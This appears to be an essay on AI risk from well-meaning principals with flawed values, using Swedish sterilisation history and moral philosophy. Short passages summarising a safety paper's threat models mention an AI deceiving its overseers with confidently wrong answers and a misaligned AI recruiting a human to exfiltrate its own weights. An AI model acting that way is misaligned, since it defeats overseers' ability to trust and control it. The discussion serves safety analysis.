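# Well-intentioned people with flawed values: the AI risk that is neither misuse nor misalignment

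## Misuse, misalignment and the case they leave out

Discussions of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly distinguish misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with an AI, from misalignment, where the AI itself acts against the people who made it. Some harm would fit neither description. Suppose a public health board in the 1930s has a capable AI. The board acts within the law, and its members believe they are sparing children a life of misery. They ask the AI to find people who are unfit to be parents and to arrange for doctors to sterilise them, and the AI obeys. Thousands of people lose the ability to have children because of the board's values, even though its members wish nobody ill.

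The board is the AI's principal, a term economists and lawyers use for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI system's principal is the person or body whose wishes it acts on, such as a user with a request, the company that developed the system, or a government that runs it in its offices. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the hoped-for relation between an AI and its principal intent alignment, meaning that the AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". A misaligned system isn't trying to do that. His stock example is an AI that tries to make a great many paperclips when people want to flourish.

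Intent alignment requires only that an AI try to do what its principal wants. An assistant who misreads an instruction, or who hasn't heard that a supplier went bankrupt, may still be trying to do what the employer wants. Better information would make that assistant more useful but no more loyal. The employer's aims don't have to be good either, so even a torturer could have an intent-aligned assistant. Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to include working out what people ought to want, and they worry that the narrow usage makes this other problem look less urgent than it is. The broader property can be called value alignment. An AI has it if its conduct fits what is morally right, or what one could justify to the people it affects, whatever its principal wants. The AI in the sterilisation board example has intent alignment but lacks value alignment.

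"What you want" might mean the board's instructions, its settled aims, or what its members would want if they knew all the facts and had reflected carefully (their idealised values). An AI that followed the idealised values might well refuse the board, so the problem is clearest for an AI that follows the board's actual aims.

### Four areas of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) draws the usual distinction more carefully. It sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means roughly a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and severe harm means incidents grave enough to "significantly harm humanity". The paper considers four areas of risk.

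- Misuse: a user, against the developer's intent, "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm". An AI might help a hacker to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". It might give confident answers that its human overseers can't fault, while knowing that the answers are wrong.
- Mistakes: the AI system produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", but did not know that they would have harmful consequences which the developer did not intend. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
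- Structural risks: harms from "multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems", where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent them.

"Knowingly" covers a model with an "instinctive" bias, and also a model whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. So a model with sincere but bad values counts as misaligned, but the list has no category for a government or developer with such values, because misalignment is defined relative to what the developer intended. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their definition narrower than much of what other researchers have called alignment.

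The paper uses four areas to group together pathways to harm that similar safeguards could block. One feature that separates them is "which actor, if any, has bad intent", since the measures that stop a malicious person mostly differ from those that stop a malicious machine. Against misuse, the paper proposes keeping dangerous capabilities away from people likely to abuse them by protecting the model from theft, limiting access to vetted users, monitoring requests and training the model to refuse harmful ones. Against misalignment, it proposes improving the oversight under which the model learns and, in case that fails, treating the model as a security team treats an employee it doesn't trust.

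Shah and colleagues set aside the other two areas, structural risks and mistakes. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. Mistakes involve no adversary, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. The sterilisation board's case has no adversary either, but testing would not reveal the problem, because it would confirm that the AI finds the people the board wants to find.

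DeepMind's researchers state that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", so the omission is not an error. As an example of overlap, they describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious human to help it smuggle out its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). But they drew up the list to choose safeguards, so if it leaves out a kind of harm, there is some reason to suspect that a safeguard is missing too.

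### The case in four conditions

The missing case is one in which all of the following hold.

1. The AI serves faithfully. It competently does what its principal wants, without deceiving the principal or pursuing a goal of its own.
2. The principal bears no malice. They want things to go well and believe that what they are doing is right.
3. The principal is not careless. They look into the facts and listen to objections about as much as one could reasonably ask of someone in their position.
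4. The principal's values are flawed. Either the values are mistaken, and rank things wrongly, or they are parochial, and leave out some who count.

Someone who meets the conditions on malice and care is a sincere principal, even if their values are flawed. People disagree about how much care is enough and by what standard a value counts as flawed.

The conditions exclude more familiar problems. If the AI deceives its principal or does the job badly, the fault lies with the AI, and engineers can look for it there. If the principal wants people to suffer, the case is ordinary misuse. If the principal doesn't bother to check, it is negligence, which courts have long experience with. If the principal's values are sound, the AI's faithful service is what everyone hoped for.

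Real people seldom meet these conditions exactly, which is one reason to test the conditions against historical cases as well as invented ones. A single example would be too easy to explain away, so it is better to have three that differ in how sure anyone can be that the values are wrong.

### Case A: the sterilisation board

A national board in the mid-1930s has legal authority to approve sterilisations. Its members have concluded from the textbooks of their day that mental deficiency runs in families. They give a capable AI access to the records of asylums and poor-relief offices. The AI identifies everyone who meets the legal criteria, drafts the applications, schedules the operations and reports honestly to the board.

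Everything in this case except the AI is real. Sweden's parliament passed sterilisation laws in 1934 and 1941 with the parties largely in agreement, and doctors operated under them until the end of 1975. *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935–1975* (2000), the report of a state inquiry (1997 års steriliseringsutredning), reconstructs what happened. The 1934 law applied only to people whom the authorities judged incapable of consent, so nobody sterilised under it had applied for the operation or agreed to it, as the inquiry had noted in its interim report, *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935-1975, Ekonomisk ersättning* (1999).

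The 1941 law in principle required consent, except from people judged unable to give it. It allowed sterilisation on three grounds: eugenic (the person might pass on mental illness, "feeble-mindedness" or a serious disease or defect), social (the person was plainly unfit to bring up children) and medical (pregnancy would endanger a woman's life or health). Both laws prohibited physical force but allowed persuasion, and Medicinalstyrelsen, the medical board that granted the permits, encouraged the staff of institutions to use it.

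Doctors in Sweden reported nearly 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, 93 per cent of them on women. Researchers for the inquiry read a sample of 1,074 applications to estimate how many of these people had really been willing. The Swedish government's *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935–1975* (2001) gives their approximate figures.

| How the sterilisation came about | Share | Estimated number |
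|---|---|---|
| On the person's own free initiative | about half | 31,000 |
| Without consent | 9% | just under 6,000 |
| With formal consent, under conditions resembling coercion | 24% | 15,000 |
| With consent, but with signs of persuasion or pressure | 10% | 6,000 |
| Impossible to classify | 7% | 4,000 |

About 21,000 people were sterilised under coercion or something close to it, most of them in the first twenty years. For example, some patients could leave an institution, and some women could have an abortion, only if they agreed to be sterilised. The full total of 63,000 would overstate the harm, since many women sought the operation themselves and later said they were content with it.

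Many of the people responsible probably meant well. 1997 års steriliseringsutredning judged that many decisions may have come from a genuine will to do good, combined with false beliefs about the world, and that the decision-makers were probably convinced they were often preventing births into intolerable lives or homes. They also had less benevolent motives, including concern about the cost to local authorities and the supposed quality of the population's "stock". These opinions were mainstream. According to *Race biology*, the leaders of both the Social Democrats and the Conservatives had backed the founding of a state institute for racial biology in 1921. *Suitable Sweden* places the first sterilisation law in a decade of welfare reform, when an official commission was also recommending sex education and an end to the ban on spreading information about contraceptives.

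Bad science was part of what went wrong in A, but so were flawed values. Even a correct theory of heredity would not show that a state may sterilise someone who refuses, or who has never had a say. For that, the board also needed the view that the individual's interest must give way to society's, which the inquiry found dominant for most of the period. That view is a value judgement, so better genetics alone would not have removed it.

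The historical board, Medicinalstyrelsen, was more careless than malicious. Gunnar Dahlberg, head of the race-biology institute, was expressing doubts about the eugenic benefits of sterilisation in the early 1940s. In 1948 the board reminded doctors that many cases of "feeble-mindedness" were not hereditary, and that people sterilised young as "feeble-minded" had fairly often turned out, a few years later, to have much higher or normal intelligence. Yet it left its 1947 guidance, which pressed for more sterilisations, unchanged until 1975. It treated parents' right to comment on a child's sterilisation as a formality, and usually answered complaints with a short standard reply. In 1947 the parliamentary ombudsman criticised institutions for making discharge conditional on sterilisation, which he thought broke the consent rule of the 1941 law, but the inquiry found no visible response from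 parliament.

A board that carried on after all this was hardly careful, and some of the practice it oversaw was arguably unlawful. Case A therefore uses a board from the mid-1930s, before these particular warnings, and assumes that its members weigh the evidence they have. Even then, they could have reached the opposite conclusion. A sterilisation bill came before the British Parliament in 1931 and failed, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*.

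1997 års steriliseringsutredning found that some Swedish institution doctors applied for sterilisations consistently, while others did so very rarely or never and took account of objections from inmates or relatives. An AI faithfully serving the board would have ended this variation by applying the board's criteria everywhere.

Hardly anyone now defends what the board did. *Thousands of women sterilised in Sweden without consent* (Armstrong, 1997) reported that Sweden's health minister had called the sterilisations barbaric, and from 1999 the state paid 175,000 kronor in compensation to each person with an approved claim. This near-unanimity makes A useful, because it is hard to dismiss the case by saying that values are a matter of taste. It also makes A a little too easy, because a reader today knows the answer and may suppose that a decent person in 1935 would have known it too.

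### Case B: the food ministry

A ministry is responsible for ending hunger in a poor country. Its officials are honest and consult widely, but they give the suffering of animals no weight. They ask an AI to design the most productive livestock system it can. The AI chooses the breeds, feed, housing and slaughter schedule that yield the most food for the money, and hunger ends.

The plan is a triumph if animal suffering counts for nothing, but if it counts for much, the ministry has done something terrible on an enormous scale as well as something very good. Thoughtful people who agree on all the facts about the farms still disagree about how much it counts, and there is no later verdict to settle the question. Anyone who wants the AI to hesitate here has to either take a side in an unresolved moral dispute or find a reason to hesitate that doesn't depend on taking one. This difficulty is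 easy to overlook in A because the dispute there is over.

### Case C: the founder's charter

The founder of a new self-governing community sincerely believes in a creed. She has thought about it for decades and invited criticism, and the first members join freely. She asks an AI to write a charter that embodies the creed, then enforce it for centuries by interpreting its clauses, detecting breaches and blocking amendments that would weaken it. The AI does this faithfully, long after she is dead.

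Suppose the creed has a flaw, perhaps a small one in a mostly admirable charter, that neither the founder nor her critics can see. The people it will harm have not yet been born, and by the time they can object, the AI will be enforcing the wishes of someone who can no longer change her mind. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions have become impossible to change for a very long time. Sweden's parliament could replace its sterilisation law in 1975, when opinion had shifted, but the founder has asked for a charter that shifts in opinion can't change.

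## What makes a value flawed, and by whose standard

People use the phrase "bad values" for at least four different things, and only two of them are flawed values.

A false factual belief can lead a decent person to do something terrible. An official who pipes poisoned water to a village because she thinks the well is clean has nothing wrong with her values, and a chemist's report would stop her. Someone with a mistaken ranking of values knows the facts but weighs them wrongly, like a hospital director who cares more about tidy records than about whether patients live. Someone with parochial values may otherwise weigh things sensibly but leave out some of those who count. A slave-owner could be fair and even tender to everyone he regarded as a person. In ordinary disagreement, neither side need be mistaken. Two health ministers with the same budget and evidence, for example, might choose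 differently between hospices and vaccines.

The boundaries aren't sharp. The food ministry in case B might ignore animals because its officials think chickens feel no pain, because they think the pain is real but trivial next to hunger, or because they never thought to count animals. One test is whether learning the facts would change what they do. If a convincing study of pain in chickens would make them redesign the farms, their error was factual.

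The difference between a factual error and a value error matters because an AI that knows more than its principal can often correct a factual error by reporting what it knows. Faithful service even requires this, since an official who wants to supply a village with water would want to know that the water is poisoned. A principal with a value error can hear all the relevant facts and still go ahead with the same plan.

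In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) doubts that the distinction makes much difference to guilt. He imagines two people who advocate genocide against Jews. One thinks it is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and the other believes that Jews are conspiring to overthrow civilisation. Williams thinks the two are about equally guilty because both are engaged in the same catastrophic project. He may be right about guilt, but only the conspiracy theorist might stop after learning that there is no conspiracy.

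### What better facts would have done in case A

The sterilisation board made errors of both kinds. Its factual errors were believing that "mental deficiency" mostly runs in families and that sterilising people would make it much rarer. Even if it did mostly run in families, sterilisation would not have made many of the conditions much rarer.

Suppose that a condition appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene variant, and that 1 person in 10,000 has it. If people pair up at random, the variant makes up 1 in 100 copies of that gene, and about 1 person in 50 carries a single copy without any sign of it. People with the condition carry 1 per cent of all copies of the variant. So if the board sterilised every one of them before they had children, the variant would become about 1 per cent rarer in the next generation. Halving the number of people with the condition this way would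 take about forty generations, or roughly a thousand years.

This is a strong objection on the board's own terms, but it doesn't cover every condition. If a single copy of a variant is enough to cause an illness, nobody carries it unseen, and sterilisation could make it much rarer quite quickly. Better genetics didn't end eugenics either. In *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, Roberts and Slater (1948) told readers of the *Eugenics Review* that single genes account for most definite hereditary defects but rarely for the differences between normal people. They still considered eugenics practical. Ramsden (2006), in *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection*, describes a quest for a "democratic eugenics" in the post-war United States.

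The Swedish record supports the same conclusion. The social ground in the 1941 law did not depend on a theory of heredity, and the medical board kept its guidance even after its own warning to doctors in 1948. Correcting the facts would probably have reduced the number of sterilisations, perhaps by a lot, but it's hard to believe it would have ended them.

If the board kept its false beliefs about genetics but held that no state may sterilise a person who hasn't freely agreed, the coerced operations would stop. The value error therefore caused more of the harm in A than the factual error did. The value error was mainly to rank society's interest above the individual's. The factual error supported that ranking, because it is easier to override individuals if you believe that society is degenerating.

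### Four standards

To call the board's ranking mistaken, one needs something to measure it against.

Moral realists judge a value by moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is a moral fact that forced sterilisation is wrong, it was wrong in 1935 even if everyone approved of it. But realists disagree about what the moral facts are, and it is unclear how much those facts would settle. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a recent book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, grants that realism about value may be easy to defend, since value may be no more mysterious than other high-level properties. Many realists, however, have wanted facts that also settle what to do. Without such facts, someone could accept that an act is wrong and still ask why they should care.

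One standard is the principal's own idealised values. By this standard, a value is flawed if the person who holds it would give it up after learning everything relevant and thinking hard. This doesn't require independent moral facts. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* likens ethics without such facts to making a map with no territory. People who accept that picture may say that the truth they seek is whatever they would conclude at the end of their own reflection.

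By the standard of justifiability to those affected, a value is flawed if acting on it means treating others in ways they could reasonably reject. The principal does not decide whether a value meets this standard. The answer depends heavily on who counts as affected and what counts as reasonable.

The last standard is the judgement of later generations. They can see how things turned out and usually have less at stake, but they will not necessarily be wiser.

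| Standard | A: sterilisation board | B: food ministry | C: founder's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral facts | Flawed on almost any account of what the facts are | Flawed if animal suffering counts for much, which remains in dispute | Flawed, because the example assumes a flaw |
| Principal's idealised values | Flawed for members who would recoil on reflection, perhaps not for all | Depends on what the officials would come to care about | Flawed only if the founder would see the flaw with more information |
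| Justifiability to those affected | Flawed, since the patients could reasonably refuse | Depends on whether anyone owes animals a justification | Acceptable to the first members, but not to people born later |
| Later generations | Flawed | No verdict yet | Unreliable, because the charter shapes the judges |

The verdicts on A nearly agree, so one can condemn the board without deciding which standard is right. Judging B requires that decision. Justifiability doesn't avoid the dispute about animals, because a hen can't reject anything. Someone would have to speak for her, and appointing that person already assumes that hens count.

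The standards give different results in C. The founder has reflected for decades and answered every critic she could find, so her idealised values may well include the flaw. The charter fails the justifiability standard even if nobody knows what the flaw is, because people born under it can object that they have no way to change it. The judgement of later generations is unreliable here. After two centuries of the AI's enforcement, the members may praise the creed because they have never lived under anything else.

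### The ideally coherent Caligula

Relying on idealised values to decide what an AI should do has the advantage that the AI could defer to its principal's better judgement and take no side in moral philosophy. The hardest example for this approach is the "ideally coherent Caligula", whom the philosopher Allan Gibbard discussed in 1999. This version of the cruel Roman emperor thinks he has good reason to torture people for fun. He has all the facts, makes no errors of logic and has no conflicting values, and more reflection only makes him surer.

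Caligula is a problem for constructivism, the view that what people have reason to do depends on their own value judgements and what follows from them. Sharon Street has developed one of the best-known versions, which leaves plenty of room for error, as *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains. If a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, she has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realised that nothing else will get her there in time. Suppose a man judges that he must eat a bowl of chili and also that he must live a long and healthy life. If the chili contains nuts to which he is allergic, he is wrong that he must eat it, because he cares more deeply about living. Similarly, a member of the sterilisation board could be wrong by his own standards if he cared more deeply about not humiliating people than about saving public money.

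Caligula has no deeper judgement that conflicts with his cruelty. It seems to follow that he has reason to torture people, and Street accepts that a coherent enough eccentric would have the reasons he thinks he has.

Coherence may be harder to achieve than it sounds. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasure and pain, except on Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain like anyone else. On one reading, which *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) takes from Street, his preferences change at midnight. His Monday self happily schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday, and his Tuesday self regrets it, so the two are in conflict. Some other bizarre values may also prove incoherent once someone spells them out. Caligula's values don't have this problem, because he wants the same thing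 every day and the people who suffer for it are others.

Caligula's values can still count as flawed by the other standards. If there are independent moral facts, cruelty for fun is surely wrong. His victims can reasonably reject what he does to them, and later generations will condemn him unless they share his tastes. This may not give Caligula any reason he would recognise, but nobody needs his agreement to decide whether an AI should help him.

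Caligula isn't a sincere principal, because he wants people to suffer, but a sincere principal could cause similar suffering. A judge might be convinced that heretics deserve torment, take no pleasure in it, and be willing to accept the same punishment if he became a heretic himself. The researcher David Althaus is most worried about fanatical ideologies and malevolent traits such as sadism. A sadist fails the condition on malice, but a fanatic might meet it. If the judge would still hold his creed after reflection, an AI that follows his idealised values will torture heretics just as an obedient one would.

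The method can also fail to give an answer. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone at a café who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also the salad over the soup. On Street's view, a contradictory pair like this doesn't amount to two genuine judgements, so she seems to have no reason to order either. An official in B who felt equally sure that hunger must end by any means and that no animal may live in misery might also leave an AI without an answer, with much worse consequences.

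### Williams's argument that grave error is normal

Coherent fanatics may be rare, but Williams argues that serious moral error is not rare among ordinary, well-meaning people, and that present liberal societies, particularly the United States, are probably doing grave wrong without knowing it. He calls such wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), it is large in scale, and responsibility for it spreads widely through the society, including to people who merely failed to oppose it.

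His inductive argument runs as follows.

1. A society can do grave wrong while acting on moral views that it sincerely holds.
2. Almost every other society has done so.
3. Present societies are in much the same position to judge themselves as those societies were.
4. So present societies are probably doing grave wrong unawares.

To support the opening premise, Williams supposes that some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the human condition. He says their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserve, but it couldn't make their lives a moral success. Some philosophers would reject this because they hold that morality never condemns an innocent mistake. But even if nobody is to blame, the victims' deaths are enough to decide whether an AI should help.

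To support premise 2, Williams challenges the reader to name one other society that avoided all of systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. He can win this challenge easily, because a society fits the pattern if it did any one of these. He also admits that he is not a historian and is relying on his own impression. This matters most for the claim that the wrongdoers believed in what they were doing, since many may have known better or avoided finding out.

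Williams's argument also appears circular, because he uses present values to condemn the past and then concludes that present values are unreliable. But there is reason to doubt present values either way. If they are right about slavery and torture, then most past societies went badly wrong, as he says, and if they are wrong even about those, present societies are already making a serious mistake.

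The weakest step is premise 3. Williams compares modern people with the Romans, who congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice but didn't see how much was still wrong with a society that kept slaves and crucified people. Modern societies have some advantages the Romans lacked, such as a long record of moral mistakes to learn from and a vote for most of the adults whom a new mistake would hurt. Williams replies that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. This reply counts more against the view that present values are perfect than against the view that the remaining errors are smaller. But votes don't protect animals or people not yet born, so large errors in how societies treat them could easily survive.

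The disjunctive argument doesn't rely on history. A society can be wrong about who has moral standing, how to punish, how much the rich owe the poor, or how much present generations owe future ones, and it can often err in either direction. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, this is as wrong as killing a million people. The food ministry in B could be doing something comparable.

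Williams supposes that someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices is not catastrophic, and that the 15 questions are independent. The chance that none of the practices is catastrophic is then 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so more likely than not at least one is.

The result depends heavily on both the 5 per cent figure and the assumption of independence. With a 1 per cent chance of error on each practice, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 54 to 14 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance on each, it would be only 5 per cent if the 15 errors always occurred together, and 75 per cent if no two could occur together. Williams considers his figures conservative, because a full list would be longer and because some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. But other errors share a cause. If people have very strong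 duties to help strangers, for example, present societies are probably wrong about aid, refugees and several other things at once. This is a good argument that the risk is substantial, but the claim that it exceeds one half depends on numbers he chose for illustration.

Even if Williams is right, he hasn't identified the error, so an AI can't use his argument to decide which request to refuse. Playing safe on each issue doesn't work either, because a country can err by fighting too many wars or too few. He recommends that societies learn to notice their mistakes sooner and change course more easily. His example is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, since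 they might have been wrong. The same reasoning counts against the founder's charter in C, whatever her creed contains.

His programme has its own hazards. Because the hidden wrong may be as bad as slavery, Williams would consider sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed up moral and scientific progress, if there were reason to think they would work. His examples include reducing privacy so that researchers can collect more data, and having medicine put keeping people productive ahead of prolonging the lives of the old. He concedes that such measures might turn out to be wrongs that need reversing. A well-meaning government that gave this programme to a faithful AI would be a good fourth test case.

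### Whether "flawed" just means "not mine"

Williams writes mainly for fellow moral realists, and a relativist can reject his first premise. In a comment on a blog post that shares his title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, one reader argues that people a hundred years from now may decide that the society of 2025 had moral catastrophes, but "there's no one true reference frame". On this view, calling the sterilisation board's values flawed only means that one doesn't share them.

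That doesn't fit the way people doubt themselves. An official who wonders whether she is wrong about animals isn't wondering whether her values are her own. Idealised values make sense of her worry without independent moral facts, because she may be asking what she would think if she knew more. Gibbard's expressivism offers another way to make sense of it. On this view, moral judgements express something like plans for how to live and don't describe a moral reality. Kurth, in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, examines Gibbard's claim that expressivism still leaves room for a certain kind of innocent mistake. If Gibbard is right, one can reject independent moral facts and still say that a blameless person has got something wrong.

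The best reply to the relativist, though, is that even if "flawed" does mean "not mine", someone still has to decide whose values the AI will act on. A woman whom the board wants to sterilise can call the board's values flawed, and the board can say the same of hers. Relativism gives no reason to choose the board's values merely because the board is the principal. The relativist faces the same practical question as everyone else, and can answer it in any of the same ways except by appealing to values that are correct regardless of who holds them.

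### Whether people want to find their mistakes

Williams's remedy works only if people act on better moral ideas once they have them. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog applies his inductive argument to a world with very capable AI in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, and doubts they will. Most people who decide they ought to give up meat don't do it, and the blogger expects world leaders to ignore an AI adviser whose moral conclusions sound strange. The blogger worries more about wild animals than farm animals, because most people already dislike factory farming and would end it if that were easy, but want wild nature to stay as it is, including the starvation and disease. In this report's terms, factory farming might persist through weak motivation alone, but the neglect of wild animals would be a parochial value.

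Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and moral philosophy, argued in 2021 that AI researchers tend to imagine people who suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to reason their way out. He thinks this describes moral philosophers and very few others. In his view, morality is "in large part a status game" for most people, who hold and display the values that win respect from their group. They can't easily discuss this, because admitting that they hold a value for status would lower their status.

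Dai drew on the journalist Will Storr, whose examples include the birth control campaigner Marie Stopes. Stopes thought the community had an urgent duty to make parenthood impossible for people she considered unfit. Her views were similar to those of the sterilisation board, and in 2008 the Royal Mail put her on a stamp. Storr also cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because many living donors give a kidney to a relative, who would almost certainly know who the donor was. Other critics complain that writers who explain behaviour by status seldom define the term and can use it to explain any behaviour after the fact.

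Dai's account is compatible with sincerity, since someone can absorb a value from a status-conscious group and believe it completely. It threatens the appeal to idealised values, which assumes that people would use better information and more time to look for their mistakes. One critic replied that people's real values are largely genetic and include some concern for others, and that status only affects which values they profess. An AI that learned the real values could then ignore the professed ones. Dai asked for evidence of this and pointed out that weak concern for others hasn't stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality.

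Another critic was more hopeful, arguing that people can start with poor values and improve them over time if they keep their freedom and have a trustworthy AI to consult. Dai answered that people might well ask such an AI to make them more moral, but that many would mean, in part, that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe.

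## When a person with bad values counts as acting in good faith

Someone who asks an AI to quiet her moral doubts may mean well, but it is less clear that she is being careful. A sincere principal must be free of both malice and carelessness, so we need to know what counts as each, and whether a person can be badly wrong about morality without either.

### Grades of fault

Criminal lawyers need exact definitions of fault, because the seriousness of an offence can depend on them. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for American legislatures, has influenced the fault provisions of twenty-five US states, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022). The Code has four levels of fault, each describing a person's attitude to one particular feature or result of what they do. Suppose that some of the sterilisation board's patients die in surgery.

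| Grade | Attitude to a harmful result | A board member, if patients die in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious object | He sends patients to surgery in order to kill them |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is practically certain | He only wants them sterilised, but knows that some will almost certainly die |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | He has heard that the surgeon drinks, and sends patients to him anyway |
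| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | He never asks who is operating |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in the same situation, so a small lapse doesn't count as either. The Code uses "intentionally" to mean "purposely".

"Careless" translates easily into these terms as reckless or negligent, but "malicious" doesn't. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code avoids words like "maliciously" because they have no fixed meaning. Malice can't simply be purpose or knowledge, because the board in case A sterilises people on purpose and the food ministry in case B may know that its hens will suffer, yet neither believes it is doing wrong.

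The four grades don't measure that belief. Under the Code, a person can usually commit an offence without having any reason to think it is one. The Code makes an exception for someone who reasonably relies on a statute later found invalid, which would protect the Swedish doctors if a court had struck down the 1934 law. But these rules deal with mistakes about the law. Someone who knows the facts and the law and is wrong only about morality gets no defence from that mistake, and needs none if the law permits what he does. Whether he is still at fault is a question for moral philosophy.

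### Huck Finn, Himmler and Edwards

Following one's conscience is not enough for good faith. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) compares how three people with a bad morality dealt with sympathy, by which Bennett means every kind of fellow-feeling. He calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape slavery on a raft. Huck learned his principles in rural Missouri and has never questioned that a slave is property, so he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. Bennett points out that Huck can think of plenty of arguments for giving Jim up and none for protecting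 him, and he is ashamed of his own weakness.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, praised his SS generals for seeing hundreds of corpses and remaining "decent fellows". He told his physician that killing the Jews would be a great burden to him, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which the physician attributed to inner conflict. Bennett concludes that Himmler felt sympathy but acted on his morality instead. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, seems to have had no such conflict. He taught that sinners deserve to burn for ever and that the saints in heaven will watch without pity. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's.

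The evidence about Himmler is open to doubt because much of it comes from a speech to his own men and a conversation with his doctor, and he may well have wanted to sound conscientious in both. But Bennett only needs such a person to be possible, and he adds that some of the churchmen who had heretics tortured must have suffered from the same conflict.

If Himmler did believe he was doing right, such a belief doesn't rule out malice. A better test is whether a person would be glad to reach their goal while sparing the victims. The sterilisation board would have welcomed a cure for "mental deficiency". Himmler's goal was to destroy the Jews, so sparing them would have defeated it. The judge who torments heretics because he thinks they deserve it is harder to classify. He might be glad if they all recanted, or he might think, as Edwards did, that justice demands the punishment anyway.

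Bennett's advice is for people whose morality seems fine to them. Since nobody can pick out which of their present principles are bad, he recommends keeping one's sympathies sharp and letting them influence one's principles. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there made him almost a pacifist. Bennett also thinks principles should sometimes override sympathy. A mother may have to hand a screaming child to the doctor, and he thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War despite many ghastly incidents.

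A principal who works through an AI may feel less of this pressure. Some of the Swedish doctors who rarely applied for sterilisations may have been in Huck's position, unable to refute the official view but unwilling to apply it to a patient they knew. A board that receives honest reports from an AI could decide on sterilisations without meeting the patients.

### Rosen's argument that moral ignorance often excuses

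If Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee with every reason to think it is sugar, she isn't to blame for poisoning him. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Gideon Rosen argued that the same principle covers moral ignorance, so that people who don't know they are doing wrong are to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing. He went further in *Skepticism about moral responsibility* (2004), concluding that nobody can ever be confident that a particular person is to blame for a particular act. FitzPatrick set out the argument in ten steps in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), then revised it to make it harder to answer.

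1. A person who is to blame for a wrong act is to blame for it either directly or because they are directly to blame for something earlier that led to it.
2. Nobody is directly to blame for an act unless they knew at the time that they had most reason not to do it. It makes no difference whether they were ignorant of the facts or of morality.
3. So a person who acts wrongly from ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
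4. People don't choose their beliefs, so they are to blame for ignorance only if it came from some earlier failure in managing their opinions, such as not asking a question or not stopping to think.
5. By premise 2, they are directly to blame for that failure only if they knew at the time that they ought to do better.
6. So all blame for wrongdoing goes back to a moment when someone knowingly acted against their own judgement. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia.
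7. Many people who act from moral ignorance have no such moment in their past.
8. So those people are not to blame.

In place of premise 7, Rosen's 2004 argument relied on a stronger and much less plausible claim, that one can never tell whether such a moment occurred. FitzPatrick finds the claim hard to believe, since people often know that they shouldn't be eating more ice cream even while they eat it. Guilt at the time is good evidence of akrasia. So is trying to hide what one is doing, unless the person thinks everybody else is mistaken.

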